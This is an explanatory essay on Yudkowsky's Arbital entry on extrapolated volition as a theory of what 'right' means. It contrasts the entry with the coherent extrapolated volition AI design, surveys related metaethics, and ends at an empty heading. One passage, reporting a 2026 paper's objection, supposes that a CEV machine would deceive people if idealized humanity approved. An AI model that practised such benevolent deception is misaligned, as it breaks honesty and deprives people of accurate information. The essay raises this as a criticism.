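# Extrapolated volition as a moral theory: the Arbital entry and its arguments

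## What the entry claims and how it differs from the AI design proposal

Extrapolated volition (EV) is a theory about what people mean by the word "right". On this theory, someone who asks "What is right?" is asking what they would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better. A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want under those conditions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, set out the theory in *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. Its vocabulary comes from his earlier proposal for what a superintelligent machine should do, called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

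Arbital was a website of explanations, mostly of mathematics and AI safety, that its founders hoped would grow into a successor to Wikipedia. Yudkowsky designed it and Alexei Andreev programmed it. Andreev's *Arbital postmortem* says that the two began work in January 2015, opened a private version to MIRI at the end of that year, and ended the project in 2017. Arbital's *By Likes* page lists Yudkowsky as the entry's author. He wrote it between about 2015 and 2017, the period that LessWrong's *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles* gives for his work on the site. LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, took over Arbital's public pages in February 2025 (*Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*) and now hosts a copy of the entry.

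The theory belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with what sort of property goodness or rightness is. Normative ethics is concerned with which things are good and which acts are right, for instance whether a person may ever lie. The word "normative" in the entry's title is therefore a little misleading. The entry doesn't list duties or rank outcomes, and on its companion page, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky calls the theory "metaethical". The title is partly justified, because anyone who could work out a person's EV would learn what that person ought to do. The theory alone doesn't settle whether eating cows is right, but if a trustworthy and very intelligent AI told you that, after some thought, you would not want to eat them, then on Yudkowsky's view you would have learned something about whether it is right.

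### The thesis and its examples

The Arbital entry claims that, insofar as a person who asks "What is right?" is asking something meaningful, the question is about what "a certain logical function" yields when applied to possible worlds. A logical function is a rule that assigns an output to each input, whether or not anyone works it out. Here the inputs are ways the world could be, and the outputs are verdicts on them. Yudkowsky adds that the function is "analytically identical to the result of extrapolating our current decision-making process", where "analytically" means that the identity comes from what "right" means. To extrapolate a decision process is to imagine it improved, and he gives the improvements as questions: "What if I knew more?", what if I had time to consider more arguments, what if I understood myself better and had more self-control?

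The word "current" means that "right", as a person uses it at a given moment, refers to the result of extrapolating that person as they are then. A pill that made you want to kill people would therefore not make killing right in the sense you now give the word. The phrase "insofar as" allows that some ordinary moral talk may simply be confused.

On the companion page, Yudkowsky words the thesis in terms of an idealized self that knows all the facts, has considered all the arguments and has perfect self-knowledge. This is not equivalent to the wording with "more", which sets no endpoint. A person who knew somewhat more than they do now might want things that they would not want if they knew everything.

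In the entry's simplest example, which involves no moral question, a friend asks you to bring orange juice from the refrigerator. You find lemonade but no orange juice. You suppose that your friend would want the lemonade if they knew what you know about the refrigerator, so you bring that. You have changed one belief in your model of your friend's mind and worked out what the altered friend would ask for. Yudkowsky (2004) had used a similar case in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the paper that introduced CEV. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B all along.

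These cases are easy because the missing fact changes how each person should pursue their goal, but not the goal itself. The friend presumably wanted a cold drink, and Fred certainly wanted a diamond. Either of them would also accept the correction as soon as they looked in the refrigerator or the box. In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky calls this a short "distance", meaning that the extrapolated wish would be easy to explain to the person as they are now. Moral questions often involve longer distances and can involve changes in what a person wants for its own sake.

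The entry has three directions in which to extrapolate a person:

- Increased knowledge, which covers facts and the likely outcomes of actions. The orange juice case belongs here.
- Increased consideration of arguments, which means being able to take in more of the possible arguments and to judge whether they are valid.
- Increased reflectivity, which means more knowledge of oneself and, "to some degree", more self-control.

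To show how arguments can change what you want, Yudkowsky imagines that you want revenge on the Capulet family. You may have every fact about the Capulets right, yet you could lose the desire for revenge after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations over time. Such a talk would be full of facts about feuds, so knowledge and argument overlap, but the argument also connects those facts to your own grudge in a way you had not. And unlike the orange juice, revenge may have been something you wanted for itself. Yudkowsky excludes arguments that work by "hacking" the brain, so the extrapolation needs some standard for distinguishing being reasoned out of revenge, which counts as an improvement, from a stimulus that simply flips your opinion, which does not.

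The example for self-knowledge is a campaign to outlaw green shoes. You believe you support it out of the goodness of your heart. If you could see a printout of your emotions at work, you would find a good deal of bitterness toward people who wear green shoes, and this would change your mind. The printout is additional information, in this case about you. It changes your mind only if you already think bitterness is a poor reason for a law, so a campaigner who was content to legislate out of spite could read it and still support the ban.

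The 2004 paper has a grimmer version that makes that extra premise explicit. Fred decides to murder Steve because he hates him, but rationalizes the decision by saying that Steve hurts people. Yet Fred believes that hatred is never a proper reason to kill, and he hopes to become a person who does not hate. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition. This conclusion depends on siding with one part of Fred against another, and Yudkowsky grants in the entry that self-control raises the question of which parts of a self should govern the rest.

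None of this permits people to overrule one another. In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky warns that in everyday life nobody should extrapolate a friend's volition past the point where the friend would readily agree. He thinks our guesses are too unreliable and our urge to run other people's lives for their own good is too strong. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his decision.

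### A theory about a word and a plan for a machine

CEV is an instruction for what a superintelligence should do. On the companion Arbital page, Yudkowsky describes one that would do what existing humans would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it could and knew themselves perfectly. It would act on those wants only to the extent that most of the people so extrapolated would want the same things. This instruction may be wise or safe, but it cannot be true or false in the way that EV can, since EV is a moral theory whose truth does not depend on whether computers exist.

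The two ideas also concern different people. EV concerns one person at one moment, while CEV includes every human now alive. Yudkowsky gives practical reasons for drawing the line there. He leaves out the dead, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, partly because they will not complain, and nonhuman mammals because they are not sponsoring the project and will not withdraw their support. "The people who are still alive" is also a simple boundary that those involved in the present political process can agree on. If living people's extrapolated volitions favor protecting animals or honoring the dead, the AI will do so anyway. These reasons are reasonable enough for designing a fair and workable arrangement, but they would make no sense in a theory of meaning, because what a word means does not depend on who might otherwise make trouble.

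CEV also differs from EV in looking for points on which extrapolated people converge. Nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, so the machine should prevent that, but it should leave pizza toppings alone because people might never agree on them. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so in the 2004 paper a strong, clear preference among 10 percent of humanity might prevail over a weak, muddled one among 60 percent. The paper also describes extrapolating people as if they had "grown up farther together", including their influence on one another. The three directions in the entry contain no such social element. EV does not combine different people's wants, and Yudkowsky thinks it unlikely that all humans are asking the same moral question when they ask what is right.

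Yudkowsky's own worst case for CEV shows how far it can diverge from EV. Suppose that 90 percent of people, after any reasonable extrapolation, would endorse a world in which they had rights themselves but could create artificial people and hurt them, and that they would enjoy this enough to outweigh the objections of the other 10 percent. A CEV machine without safeguards would bring that world about. Under EV, a speaker among the 10 percent whose extrapolated self is appalled would be correct to call that world wrong. As a repair for CEV, Yudkowsky suggests giving the extrapolated volition of the project's contributors a yes-or-no vote on the result. If it votes no, the machine repeats the extrapolation without the parts of people that would, given unchecked power, act with no concern for others. If that fails too, the machine shuts down. EV needs no such repair because it doesn't claim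 that the majority's extrapolated wants are right for everyone.

So a person can accept CEV and reject EV. Yudkowsky came close to recommending this combination in 2004. Asked whether he proposed CEV because his moral philosophy implied that he wanted what everyone else wanted, he said no. He had his own moral philosophy, and CEV was "just my attempt not to be a jerk". He also wrote that a CEV "has no moral authority" and that he would not be obliged to change his opinions to match it. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Tarleton 2010), a later paper with the same main title as Yudkowsky's, recommends the scheme as an alternative to programming any particular normative theory into a machine. Someone who believes that moral truths exist independently of human wants could support CEV on those terms, in the hope that better-informed people would find those truths.

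The 2004 paper does not fully separate the moral theory from the AI design proposal. In one passage, Yudkowsky says that all he can do is take the reply he would give if he knew more, thought faster and were more the person he wished to be, "and call it the right answer". This is very nearly EV. It is consistent with his denial that humanity's combined improved judgment has moral authority, because the passage concerns only his own.

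The case for CEV as a policy rests largely on fairness and on the prospect that rivals could accept it. Yudkowsky writes that if you like volcano lairs and have the machine give everyone one, you are not being selfish, but you are being a jerk to everyone who does not want one. Extrapolating everybody's volition is his candidate for the least jerkish option. It also gives people who disagree something to agree on. He compares them to two scientists who believe in different values for the mass of the electron. Neither will let the other's number go into a machine, and averaging the two would satisfy neither, but both might accept a machine that reasons well from evidence. A commenter on the page doubts that equal weight for every living person is such an obvious compromise. Rich people might propose weighting by present influence, others might include future generations, and a scheme that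 sharply reduces the influence of researchers, investors and regulators seems unlikely to keep them from fighting over it. This is a serious objection to the political argument for CEV, but it does not affect the question of what "right" means.

Conversely, a person can accept EV but reject CEV as an engineering goal, as Yudkowsky does, at least for a first advanced AI. A CEV machine would pursue an open-ended mission on its own, its goal refers back to itself, and terms such as "know more" are complicated and full of value judgments. He recommends that builders start with a machine limited to specific tasks. In a 2023 note on the page, he went further and wrote that CEV "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans to try implementing anyways".

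Thomas Cederborg prompted that note by finding a flaw in one way of combining volitions, a negotiation in which a randomly chosen party becomes dictator if talks fail. Suppose that 1 percent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If talks fail, everyone else faces a 99 percent chance of heaven (+1) and a 1 percent chance of hell (−100), for an expected value of −0.01. They would do slightly better to agree to hand over the entire future and be left with nothing, which has a value of zero. Yudkowsky accepted that this rules out the random-dictator fallback. The flaw does not affect EV because it lies wholly in the bargaining, and EV involves no bargaining.

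Two papers from 2026 reject CEV as a target for other reasons. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train AI to a fixed floor. Under this floor, the objective is competence, and factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness limit how a system may pursue it. They object that CEV is "volitional all the way down", because its standard of correctness is still what people would want. If a CEV machine concluded that idealized humanity approves of some benevolent deception, it would deceive, whereas their floor forbids this regardless of anyone's volition.

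Taken as advice to developers, the objection does not count against EV as a moral theory. Kazeev and Phan claim "an objectivity of means, not of ends" for their floor because accurate information and predictable rules help with almost any goal, so a developer can insist on them without first deciding what is ultimately good. A believer in EV could adopt the floor simply because they doubt anyone's ability to carry out the extrapolation. The floor conflicts with EV only if someone adds that the deception would be wrong even if the speaker's own idealized self approved of it. Many people will want to add that, but it would need an argument about morality, and the paper's argument is mainly about what developers can specify and check.

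Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI that actively supports human flourishing in its many forms, and they list CEV among the forerunners of their program. Their goals are nearer and more practical than CEV's, and they don't assume that flourishing can "necessarily be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint". They have in mind a messy collection of actors with many different aims. If the worry is that different people's extrapolations would end in different places, EV can accept that, since it never required them to agree. It would be a problem for EV if a single person's extrapolation had no stable result, because then nothing would fix what that person's "right" refers to. But declining to assume a common endpoint for humanity doesn't show that any one person's extrapolation is unstable.

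### Where should we point a superintelligence?

In the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky motivates EV by asking where we should point a superintelligence if we could point it exactly. He describes four attitudes that people bring to this question and replies to each. According to CEV's advocates, all four conversations end at CEV, and asking what "right" means along the way leads to EV. Some of the replies support EV much more than others.

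One cynical view is that talk of what we "should" do is a cover, because whoever builds the superintelligence will decide what it does. Yudkowsky asks the cynic to imagine a programmer who is trying not to be a jerk. This programmer would not reason that every choice is equally selfish and that they may as well declare themselves God-Emperor of Earth. Some choices are less jerkish than others, and the programmer can look for the least jerkish one. In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky concedes that the cynic is partly right, since somebody still has to decide to hand decisions to humanity. The programmer example supports only a design choice. Yudkowsky assumes that being a jerk is bad without explaining what makes it bad. If anything, the example favors counting everyone's wants, whereas EV refers only to the speaker's.

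Another attitude is that the machine should obviously promote liberal democratic values, and that the danger is bad people building one that does not. Yudkowsky asks whether you might want to adjust your definition of those values a little after further discussion. If you can predict that you would, he asks, do you want to be stuck with your off-the-cuff version a million years later? On the companion page he adds that liberal democratic values are good, but so are other things, such as apple pie. The moral philosopher William Frankena listed many things that are good in themselves, starting with life, consciousness and activity, and even his list is surely incomplete.

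On nearly any account of ethics that allows people to be mistaken, this is a strong argument against fixing a machine's goals too early, but it supports EV only indirectly. Most people would rather have their revised definition than their present one, which shows that they defer to a better-informed version of themselves. Yudkowsky turns this deference into a definition of "right". But we also defer to a person with better eyesight about what is written on a distant sign, and that person's reading doesn't determine what is written there. We can't tell from the example whether the better-informed self decides what is right or merely detects it.

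If the Ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence, Yudkowsky argues, they would have told it to promote personal virtues, perhaps including a glorious death in battle. He worries that our own instructions may look as bad to our descendants, and asks what the Greeks should have done instead. They could have noticed that people sometimes change their minds and that they themselves might be wrong about some things. They would then have needed to give the machine a question it could compute, because the word "right" by itself is not one.

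Letting their values drift would not have been enough either, since "not every change is an improvement". Asking the machine to predict what people would think in a thousand years also fails. The machine's own actions would affect the answer, and if it did not act, people might have accidentally altered their own brains into permanent bliss. The Greeks needed a description of valid change that did not assume where the change would lead. Yudkowsky proposes change that comes from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better.

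Here the design argument does contribute to the theory of meaning, because it gives a reason for choosing those three directions over the mere passage of time. People already treat these ways of changing one's mind as improvements, whatever their starting point. The example also assumes that the Greeks' extrapolated selves would have given up the ideal of glorious death. On EV, a Greek who asked what was right was asking about the extrapolation of a Greek, so whether the ideal would have survived depends on Greek psychology and not on our distaste for it. Yudkowsky imagines Greeks who look at the output of their CEV machine and recoil at how few glorious deaths it contains. If their extrapolated selves had kept the ideal, a believer in EV would have to say that the Greeks' word "right" referred to something different from ours.

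The remaining attitude, which leads most directly to EV, is that we may be so confused about ethics that we should let the superintelligence work out what is right. Yudkowsky replies that if you had no information about what is right, you would have no ground for objecting to a machine that computed "rightness" by counting paperclips. Since you do object, you must already know something about the question that rules out the paperclip answer, even if you cannot list everything that is right. The task is then to find out what the question is.

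This is a good argument about meaning, and it works against anyone who treats "right" as a blank for a smarter mind to fill in. But it does not by itself establish EV. A philosopher who believes in moral facts independent of what anyone wants can agree that we know enough about those facts to rule out paperclips. On the companion page, Yudkowsky makes the much stronger claim that only his stance gives consistent answers to all the standard questions of metaethics, and he says the supporting discussion is long. He has to explain how rightness could depend on what is in a person's head without changing when those contents change.

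## Rightness as a fixed logical function

Yudkowsky's explanation in the Arbital entry begins with beliefs about rightness that most people hold before reading any metaethics. He asks what sort of thing rightness would have to be for all of them to be true.

- You can think that something is right and be mistaken. An act can be wrong without anyone knowing it, as when an uneven division of an apple pie is unfair although none of the people eating it has noticed. You can also learn more about what is right and change your mind for the better.
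- A pill that changes what you think is right does not change what is right. If a pill would convince you that it is right to murder 12-year-olds in secret, it would be absurd to reason that the murders will be fine once you have swallowed it, and that this makes it a great pill.
- The goods on Frankena's list, such as health and happiness, are mostly good, and even if we are wrong about some of them, paperclips are not the whole of the correct list. Nor could the correct method for working out what is right be "use whichever method leads to the most paperclips".

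The possibility of error and the pill make rightness look like a fact independent of us, like the mass of an electron. But our confidence about paperclips suggests that rightness can't be so independent of us that it might turn out to be anything at all.

### Tags and apples

One theory that easily fits these beliefs is that some acts and events have an irreducible property of rightness. Yudkowsky compares this property to an XML tag, a label that programmers attach to a piece of data. Happiness would have the tag, unlike paperclips. Our brains would perceive the tags imperfectly, so we could make mistakes and correct them by looking harder. A pill could make us misperceive the tags without changing which things have them.

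Yudkowsky rejects this theory for five reasons. There are no such tags. If there were, it is not obvious why we should care about them. Someone who could swap the tags could make it good to murder children, which seems impossible. Brains could not perceive the tags, and it is hard to see how evolution could have produced creatures that cared about them.

These reasons differ a good deal in strength. A believer in irreducible rightness rejects the claim that there are no tags, and need not expect physicists to find any. The point about swapping works only if an act's tag can change while the act stays the same. López de Sa (2008), in *Defending “Restricted Particularism” from Jackson, Pettit & Smith*, notes that almost everyone now accepts that two worlds alike in every descriptive respect are also alike in value. A believer in irreducible rightness who accepts this will say that nobody could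 change a murder's tag without changing the murder, but must then explain why not. The problem about perception is harder to answer. If the tags have no effect on our brains, they play no part in explaining why we believe in them, and we would hold the same moral beliefs if they were absent or attached to different things.

Yudkowsky's alternative starts with the example of six apples on a table. There are six even though no apple is tagged "6". The number comes from a logical function, "count the apples on the table", which takes a physical description and returns a number. You can miscount, then count again and correct yourself. There are still six apples when nobody is looking. A pill that makes you see seven does not add an apple, and no gadget could change the number without changing the table or the apples. Someone who often miscounts and cannot say what a number is still knows that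 the number of apples on the table is not a paperclip.

He had used a stranger example in *The Meaning of Right*, a blog post from July 2008 that contains much of the same argument. In it, a person automatically sees every group of objects as having one of five qualities, which is the remainder when you divide the number of objects by five. Seventeen objects have the same quality as two. If the person could not count, they would have five words for the qualities and might well take them for physical properties like electric charge. They would be wrong, but seventeen objects would still have a remainder of two and not three. This example is closer to the moral case than the apples are, because the person applies a rule without being able to state it.

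The apples also illustrate Yudkowsky's view that what is in your head determines which question you ask when you ask what is right, but not the answer. If human history had gone differently, our brains might have computed something other than a count when we looked at tables. We would then have been asking a different question about the apples, but there would still have been six of them.

He extends the comparison to grains of sand on a beach. If a superintelligence told you how many grains your brain would believe were there, given all the superintelligence's knowledge and much greater speed, you would learn how many there are. But we trust the extrapolated brain to get this right because we can define the number of grains without mentioning anybody's brain, and we have no such independent definition of rightness. The comparison with counting therefore shows that a property can be objective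 without being a tag, and what kind of thing rightness could be. It does not show that our moral judgments are attempts to compute any one function, as our counting plainly is.

### What goes into the function

In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky builds up to the moral function from a simple machine whose only purpose is to save children. It marks every situation in which the child lives, then marks whatever leads to one. If a button pulls a string that flips a switch, and the switch stops a train that threatens the child, the machine traces the marks back to the button and presses it. For this machine, "should" would mean "leads to the child living". The human equivalent is far larger. It covers whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, whether justice has been done, and everything else we care about.

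A list of present values would not be enough, because then nobody could be wrong about their own values. So in the Arbital entry the function has three ingredients:

- what the person values now, including the things on Frankena's list;
- the arguments that might change the person's mind about what belongs on the list;
- the conditions that the person would endorse for telling a valid argument from one that merely changes minds.

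The conditions for validity rule out "hacking". Yudkowsky's example is a rotating spiral of pixels that happens to flip people's opinions. If you learned how the spiral worked, you would not accept that it had given you a reason to change your opinion.

These standards belong to the person whose volition is extrapolated, and Yudkowsky does not look for any others. In the 2008 post he considers someone who says their disgust at interracial marriage is a moral intuition. He replies that no general rule requires people to obey their intuitions, so the person has to offer an ordinary moral argument. Yudkowsky offers one for the other side, that such a marriage hurts nobody if both partners consent. Most people's standards rank that argument above a report of disgust. But someone might still regard disgust as decisive after hearing every possible argument against it. Their function would then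 count disgust as a reason, and EV provides no further standard by which this would be a mistake.

The function consists of what you already care about and the ways you would be willing to revise it. This also explains why anyone should care about a logical function's output, which is harder to explain if rightness is a tag. You can't write the function down or compute it, so you remain uncertain about what is right, much as you are uncertain about a digit of pi you haven't calculated. In practice, you keep arguing about particular cases as before.

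### The pill

Yudkowsky ties "right" to the speaker's actual mind at the time of speaking, so that changing the mind does not change what is right, even though the function comes from a person's mind. A speaker who imagines having a different mind should therefore say that this altered self would want to do something other than what is right.

Some explanatory notation, which is not Yudkowsky's, makes the difference easier to see. Let E stand for extrapolation. Applied to a mind, it yields a function that scores possible worlds. Let *a* be your actual mind now, and let *b* be the mind you would have after taking the pill. For any imagined world *w*, EV says:

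rightness of *w* = E(*a*) applied to *w*

It does not say:

rightness of *w* = E(the mind you have in *w*) applied to *w*

In an example with invented numbers, your present function E(*a*) subtracts 100 for each murder and adds 1 for each unit of happiness. The pill would give you a mind whose function E(*b*) adds 50 for each murder and 1 for each unit of happiness. If you don't take the pill, nobody dies and there are 4 units of happiness. If you take it, you commit two murders and enjoy them, and there are 10 units.

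| | Scored by E(*a*) | Scored by E(*b*) |
|---|---|---|
| No pill: no murders, 4 units of happiness | 4 | 4 |
| Pill: 2 murders, 10 units of happiness | −190 | 110 |

EV scores both worlds by E(*a*), which gives 4 without the pill and −190 with it, so refusing the pill is right. The rejected formula scores each world by the mind you have in it. That gives 4 without the pill and 110 with it, so taking the pill is right, which is the absurd reasoning from the list of intuitions.

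The example assumes a pill strong enough to change the extrapolated result. A weaker pill might give you a belief that you would drop as soon as you thought clearly about murder, or learned that the belief came from a pill. E(*b*) would then equal E(*a*), and your belief would be an ordinary mistake. Only the stronger pill requires Yudkowsky to fix the function to your actual mind.

People's attitudes in other worlds can still matter when the function is fixed. The mind you have in *w* is part of *w*, so E(*a*) can depend on it. If a pill made you love opera, taking you to the opera might well become good, because your present function already assigns value to people hearing music they enjoy.

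*The Meaning of Right* explains the same idea in programming terms. You can treat "sexy" as a two-place function, whose inputs are an admirer and someone to admire. You can also pick one admirer's taste, label it "Sexiness_20934", and apply it to everybody, which gives a one-place function whose only input is the person admired. Yudkowsky treats "right" as a one-place function of this kind. Its input is a situation, and the result depends on whether anyone died and whether people are happy, not on whose brain is doing the judging. He writes that if someone slipped him a pill and he killed people, something other than morality would be controlling his actions.

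### After the pill

So far, you have only imagined taking the pill. If you actually took it, your actual mind would be *b*, and your word "right" would then refer to E(*b*). You would say "It was right to kill those people", and that would be true under E(*b*). Your earlier statement that killing them would be wrong was also true. The two statements don't contradict each other because "right" has changed its reference, as "I" does when a different person speaks.

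Philosophers had examined theories with this structure before Yudkowsky. Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, discusses theories that define a wrong act as one that certain people would disapprove of under certain conditions. He calls such a theory rigid if it judges every act, in every time and possible world, by the same fixed set of reactions. A rigid theory deals well with what he calls depraved reactions. If a change in the atmosphere made everyone approve of torturing people for fun, such torture would still be wrong, because their approval would not be among the reactions that count.

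Vallentyne then argues that rigid theories are really a form of objectivism. He compares wrongness to water. We may pick out water as the clear liquid that we drink and that flows in rivers, but that liquid is H2O, and water would still be H2O if something else flowed in rivers. Similarly, we may use our reactions to pick out a property of acts, such as failing to maximize happiness, that has no necessary connection with those reactions. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that rightness can be as objective as arithmetic even though human brains determine what the word refers to.

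But Vallentyne also sees a drawback. If the fixed reactions are those of the speaker's society, he writes in a note, then "wrong" works like "I", "here" and "now". "Abortion is wrong" may express one proposition at one time and a different one later. This is even more true of EV, which fixes the function for one person at one moment. Vallentyne mentions a way to avoid this, which is to let some original use of the word fix its reference for all later speakers. The pill-taker would then be wrong by the standard everyone had inherited. Yudkowsky could not adopt this without giving up the idea that the question is about the person asking it, and it would also make the meaning of our word "right" depend on whoever used it first.

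The best-known theory of this family is in David Lewis's 1989 paper *Dispositional theories of value*. According to Lewis, values are exactly those things that we would be disposed to value if conditions were ideal. By valuing he means desiring to desire, as Nolan (2021) explains in *What Would Lewis Do?*, and in the limiting case "we" may include only the speaker. Philosophers dispute whether Lewis fixes value to our actual dispositions. Vallentyne lists him among the defenders of rigid theories. López de Sa disagrees, because "we" means the speaker and those relevantly like the speaker, and the speaker could have been different. López de Sa's reading seems more natural to me as an account of the definition, which does not contain the word "actually".

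On that reading, murder would have been a value if we had been disposed, on reflection, to value it, so Lewis's theory conflicts with the intuition about the pill. That would suit what Lewis, as Nolan reports, called "subjectivism with bells and whistles". On Vallentyne's reading, the theory keeps the intuition as EV does. But people with murderous dispositions would still fix the word "value" to their own actual dispositions, and would speak truly when they called murder a value. Fixing the reference blocks a bad inference you might make before taking the pill, but it gives no reason to prefer your earlier function to your later one, except that you hold the earlier one now.

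In *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, López de Sa (2006) tests whether a word is rigid by asking whether *The Simpsons* would still be funny if everyone's sense of humor changed completely. He thinks most people would not say so, which means that what counts as "funny" changes with our reactions. He believes that moral words work the same way, but he grants that his case rests on intuitions that people often say they don't share. Most people probably don't share them in the case of the pill, since hardly anyone who hears about it beforehand would say that murder is going to become all right. Yudkowsky's rigid version better describes how people use "right" in this case.

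A reader takes the opposite view in a comment below the Arbital entry, writing that if a pill changes your values so that killing is good, then rightness changes too, and an AI that extrapolates your brain will correctly recommend futures with killing in them. The reader is right about an AI that extrapolates your brain as it is at the time. Such an AI would use E(*b*) once you had taken the pill, and designers who wanted to prevent this would have to specify your brain as it was on some earlier date. But the recommendation would be correct only in the pill-taker's sense of the word, and you have no reason to adopt that sense while you are still deciding whether to take the pill.

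Yudkowsky could add that changing what a word refers to is harmless. If a pill made you use "six" for the number five, you could truly say "There are six apples" in front of five apples, and nobody would conclude that arithmetic depends on the pill. Once you explained your new usage, nobody would think they disagreed with you about the apples. But if you explained that by "right" you now meant the output of E(*b*), your friends would still think they disagreed with you about killing.

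The same difficulty arises without any pill. Suppose a woman has a child and comes to care much more about children in general. If her earlier self would have come to care as much after learning more and hearing more arguments, she has discovered something about what is right. If not, her word "right" now names a different function. She can't run the extrapolation to find out which happened, and the two changes may feel the same to her. EV therefore allows that we can learn about right and wrong, but it makes it hard to tell when we have.

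### The heat example

In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky argues that anyone who concludes from the absence of tags that nothing is right, instead of looking for a function, is treating a missing tag as a tag with the value zero. He makes the fuller case in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*. A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them. Rescuing it means continuing, by default, to value something after you discover what it consists of.

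Yudkowsky's example is a species that values warmth for its own sake, and wants the world to be warm as well as to feel warm. Its scientists then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. When members of the species picture particles colliding, they get no sense of lovely warmth. They might despair and conclude that heat is only an illusion that particles produce in the nerves. Or they might say that the water is as warm as it ever was, and that they now know what its warmth consists of. Yudkowsky recommends the second response. Their emotions respond to the picture of the world they were born with, and it would be strange to expect physics to match that picture. Until they respond emotionally to the new picture, they can make a habit of imagining warmth whenever they imagine fast particles.

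Yudkowsky argues that "There is really no such thing as heat" expresses a value judgment, even though it sounds like a report from physics. Physics has shown that heat is not a basic ingredient of the universe. Someone who despairs at this also assumes that only a basic ingredient could be worth caring about, which no experiment has shown.

Yudkowsky does not claim that logic forces anyone to keep valuing heat. He describes a confused agent who feels the tension and wants to resolve it, an agent who has erased all feeling about warmth, and an agent who values the motion of particles as people once valued warmth. The last two are consistent and have no wish to change, so the confused agent can't choose between them just by wanting to be consistent. Yudkowsky appeals instead to the intuitions that the confused agent still has, and he expects that most people who feel the pull of warmth, or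 of rightness, would rather keep it than end up wanting nothing.

This advice looks circular when applied to "should" itself, because it says that we *should* rescue "should". Yudkowsky replies that the argument starts from a confused person's ordinary, unexamined "should". After the rescue, the clarified "should" still recommends the rescue, so he calls the loop self-consistent. He also wants people to stay ready to back out if the clarified theory has serious problems. The reply is partly fair, since any argument about what to value has to start from something the listener already values. But an agent who discarded "should" would be equally consistent, so the loop's consistency adds little support. Nearly all the support comes from the initial appeal to the ordinary "should", which will not persuade someone who doesn't already find it compelling.

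The comparison with heat also depends on how well the replacement fits. Moving particles melt ice and flow from hot things to cold ones as heat does, so there is little doubt that they are heat. Yudkowsky contrasts this with caloric, the fluid that scientists once thought heat was. Someone who had come to value caloric should drop the theory and go back to their feeling about warmth, rather than look for the nearest fluid to value instead. If the ordinary idea of rightness includes a power to move every rational mind, no logical function fits it, and rightness may look more like caloric than like heat. Yudkowsky denies that it includes this. He argues that a hunter-gatherer who has never discussed metaethics has a sense that some acts are right but no commitment about what must lie behind it, and that someone who had grown up thinking of rightness as a logical function would not find the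 idea disappointing.

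## Where the theory stands in metaethics and whom it can persuade

In the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky gives EV five labels from academic metaethics:

- Cognitivist: moral statements can be true or false, so people can be mistaken about them.
- Naturalist: rightness is not an irreducible property outside the natural world.
- Externalist: a mind can be extremely powerful without acting on what we consider moral truths.
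- Reductionist: rightness consists of something that we can describe in other terms and could in principle compute.
- More synthetic than analytic: nobody can find out everything that is right just by thinking about the word "right".

Yudkowsky also claims to have rescued moral realism, by which he means that there is a fact of the matter about how right something is. The labels "cognitivist", "naturalist" and "reductionist" follow fairly directly from identifying rightness with a logical function. The other labels are more contentious, partly because he uses some of the words in unusual senses.

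### Antecedents

Yudkowsky names three ideas as EV's closest antecedents. One is reflective equilibrium, a method that Nelson Goodman described for rules of reasoning and John Rawls for ethics. You compare your general principles with your judgments about particular cases, and revise whichever you are less willing to keep until they fit together. For example, you might give up a principle against all lying after imagining a murderer asking where your friend is hiding.

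Like reflective equilibrium, EV starts from a person's present values and allows them to be revised. But a philosopher can use reflective equilibrium to look for moral facts that don't depend on anyone's reflection, whereas Yudkowsky takes the result of an idealized reflection to be what "right" refers to. Horgan and Timmons (1996) write in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* that if a moral theory were true because it fitted our beliefs best, that would be a "constructivist" and non-realist kind of truth. The realists they discuss treat a good fit only as evidence that a theory is true.

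Ideal advisor theories, which Yudkowsky associates with John Harsanyi and Peter Railton, hold that a person's good is what a fully informed, rational version of them would want for their actual self. The words "for their actual self" matter because an advisor who knew everything would not need a dictionary but might want you to have one. Yudkowsky's function ranks whole states of the world, so it can take your ignorance into account without that qualification.

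The larger change is that EV is about rightness, while ideal advisor theories are about what is good for someone. Harsanyi, an economist, added up people's informed preferences in a utilitarian sum, after excluding antisocial ones such as sadism and envy. Railton (1986), in *Moral realism*, offers theories of both intrinsic value and rightness, and his theory of rightness counts everyone's interests from a social point of view. Both can therefore say that an act would be good for a sadist and still wrong. EV derives what is right directly from one speaker's idealized wants, so other people's interests count only as far as the speaker's extrapolated self cares about them.

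The theory most resembles Frank Jackson's moral functionalism. In *Moral Functionalism*, Jackson and Pettit (2023) argue that moral words get their meaning from their roles in "folk morality", our ordinary beliefs about right and wrong. Some of these beliefs connect non-moral descriptions to moral ones, such as that killing is typically wrong. Some connect moral claims to each other, such as that it is always permissible to do what is best. Others connect moral belief to behavior, such as that people who believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians. On their view, rightness is whatever property fills the role that "right" has in this network of beliefs. Since our present beliefs may contradict each other, Jackson and Pettit look to "mature folk morality", the version people would reach after working through the problems.

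EV likewise starts with ordinary moral beliefs and lets argument improve them, but it replaces the shared network with one person's mind at one moment. Jackson and Pettit think that ethical thinking evolved because people living in communities had to settle competing claims. A vocabulary for settling such claims works best if everyone means the same thing by it. They concede that folk morality might mature into several theories, in which case some moral disputes would be merely verbal, which they consider a drawback. Under EV, a moral dispute between any two speakers could be merely verbal for the same reason.

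### The open question

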